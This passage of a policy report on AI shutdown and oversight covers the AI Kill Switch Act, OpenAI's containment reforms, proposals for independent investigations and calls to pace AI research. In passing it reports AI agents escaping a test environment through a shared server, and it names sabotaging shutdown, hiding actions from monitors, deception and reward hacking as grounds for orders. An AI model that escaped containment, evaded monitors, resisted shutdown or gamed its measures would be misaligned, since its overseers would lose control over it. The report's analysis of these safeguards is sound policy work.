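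The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced on 23 July, would go further. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that companies would have to maintain ways to block users, reduce a model's computing power, disable particular abilities or shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. Grounds for an order would include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would carry out the order itself and might have to move customers to a backup or an earlier model, so the bill also covers how customers would manage without the system.

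The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year from outside customers. It excludes incidents during structured testing. The July attack prompted the bill, but the shutdown power would probably not have applied to it, because the attack began in a test and the model that led it had never been on sale.

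Congress may also limit what states can require. As introduced, the rival FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties on incident reporting and outside audits. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal one.

### OpenAI's reforms and outside investigators

OpenAI's plan of action addresses several of the weaknesses exposed in July. The company is barring high-risk tests from reaching the internet, even indirectly through a shared server like the one the agents used. Agents' code must run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the real one, with two independent sets of network controls around it. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them, and using its own models to look for weaknesses in its defences.

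The most relevant change for shutting systems down is a tool that will let responders find and stop tests across the whole company by type of work, type of agent or task. It could have helped with the version that staff overlooked until 29 July, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when on-call staff knew which test was running and advised letting it continue. OpenAI was still developing the tool when it published the plan on 26 August.

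OpenAI argues that when there are several independent controls, an agent must get past all of them at the same time. That is true only if staff notice and repair each breach quickly, so the company's monitoring matters as much as the number of controls. In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

Outsiders also have to rely on OpenAI's own account of its reforms. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full independent investigation should establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether they tried to deceive people, and whether they would have gone further in other conditions. It should also trace the behaviour to its origin in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

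To explain a model's behaviour, investigators would need to interview staff and study the models and their training data. Ideally, they could also have models trained without some of the data, to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR admits that this could take weeks or months and suggests a shorter first inquiry to give the public the basic facts.

The July investigation was much narrower, partly because OpenAI set its terms and the investigators couldn't run the research model. Wasil and colleagues proposed a more permanent arrangement, with government inspectors based inside AI companies, as in nuclear plants. An inspector with access to the on-call records might have heard about the message board in May. But inspectors who spent years in the same company could come to see odd alerts as normal, as the staff might, so governments would probably have to rotate inspectors between companies.

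### Is preparation enough?

Many people who build AI systems doubt that safeguards can keep up with AI progress. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. They believe their companies could be close to automating AI research. AI systems might then improve faster than people can learn to understand or control them, and society may need more time for security and oversight. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

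The signatories aren't asking for a slowdown now, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, though some go further in their personal comments. Leo Gao, of OpenAI, writes that the world is in a deadly race and must coordinate to slow it. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow down. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports support from other major developers and mixed reactions from policymakers.

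The signatories know the technology well, but their employers would benefit from a rule that held back their rivals. A slowdown would need much of the same preparation as a shutdown. Someone would have to know where the large training runs are and have authority to limit them in several countries, and companies would have to be able to afford the delay. The signatories acknowledge that the tools for this don't exist.

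Some experts think the incidents of 2026 call for better ordinary security practice. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents did exactly what they had learned to do in training, and that the security of the test environments was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the security company SentinelOne, called the Hugging Face attack negligence. He advises OpenAI on frontier risks, so he isn't a fully independent critic.

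They are right about July in one important respect. Separate logins for each agent, or a server that couldn't reach the internet, would have blocked the routes the agents used, and neither precaution is new. Their argument is less convincing for later systems. The July agents found flaws in commercial software that its maker didn't know about, and if models find such flaws faster than people can repair them, good practice will protect less than it used to. The two positions are compatible, since the signatories want time partly to improve security.

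Other critics worry about the emergency powers themselves. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that he thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use the Kill Switch bill's powers in time to stop an attack, and far more likely to misuse them or cause unforeseen problems. He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety.

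The bill's wording gives him some support. One ground for an emergency order is that an AI system pursues a goal its developer never intended. Read literally, that covers most reward hacking, such as a model altering a clock to make its program look faster. Officials would have to keep their orders proportionate, but they could still threaten a company over behaviour that every developer sees regularly. Congress could narrow the grounds, or require a judge to confirm each order within a few days, which would not delay the first response.

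Thierer's claim that the government would act too slowly is easier to test. Once a year, the department could order a company, without notice, to cut one model's computing power for ten minutes. The department would record how long the order took to reach someone who could carry it out, and whether every copy of the model slowed down.
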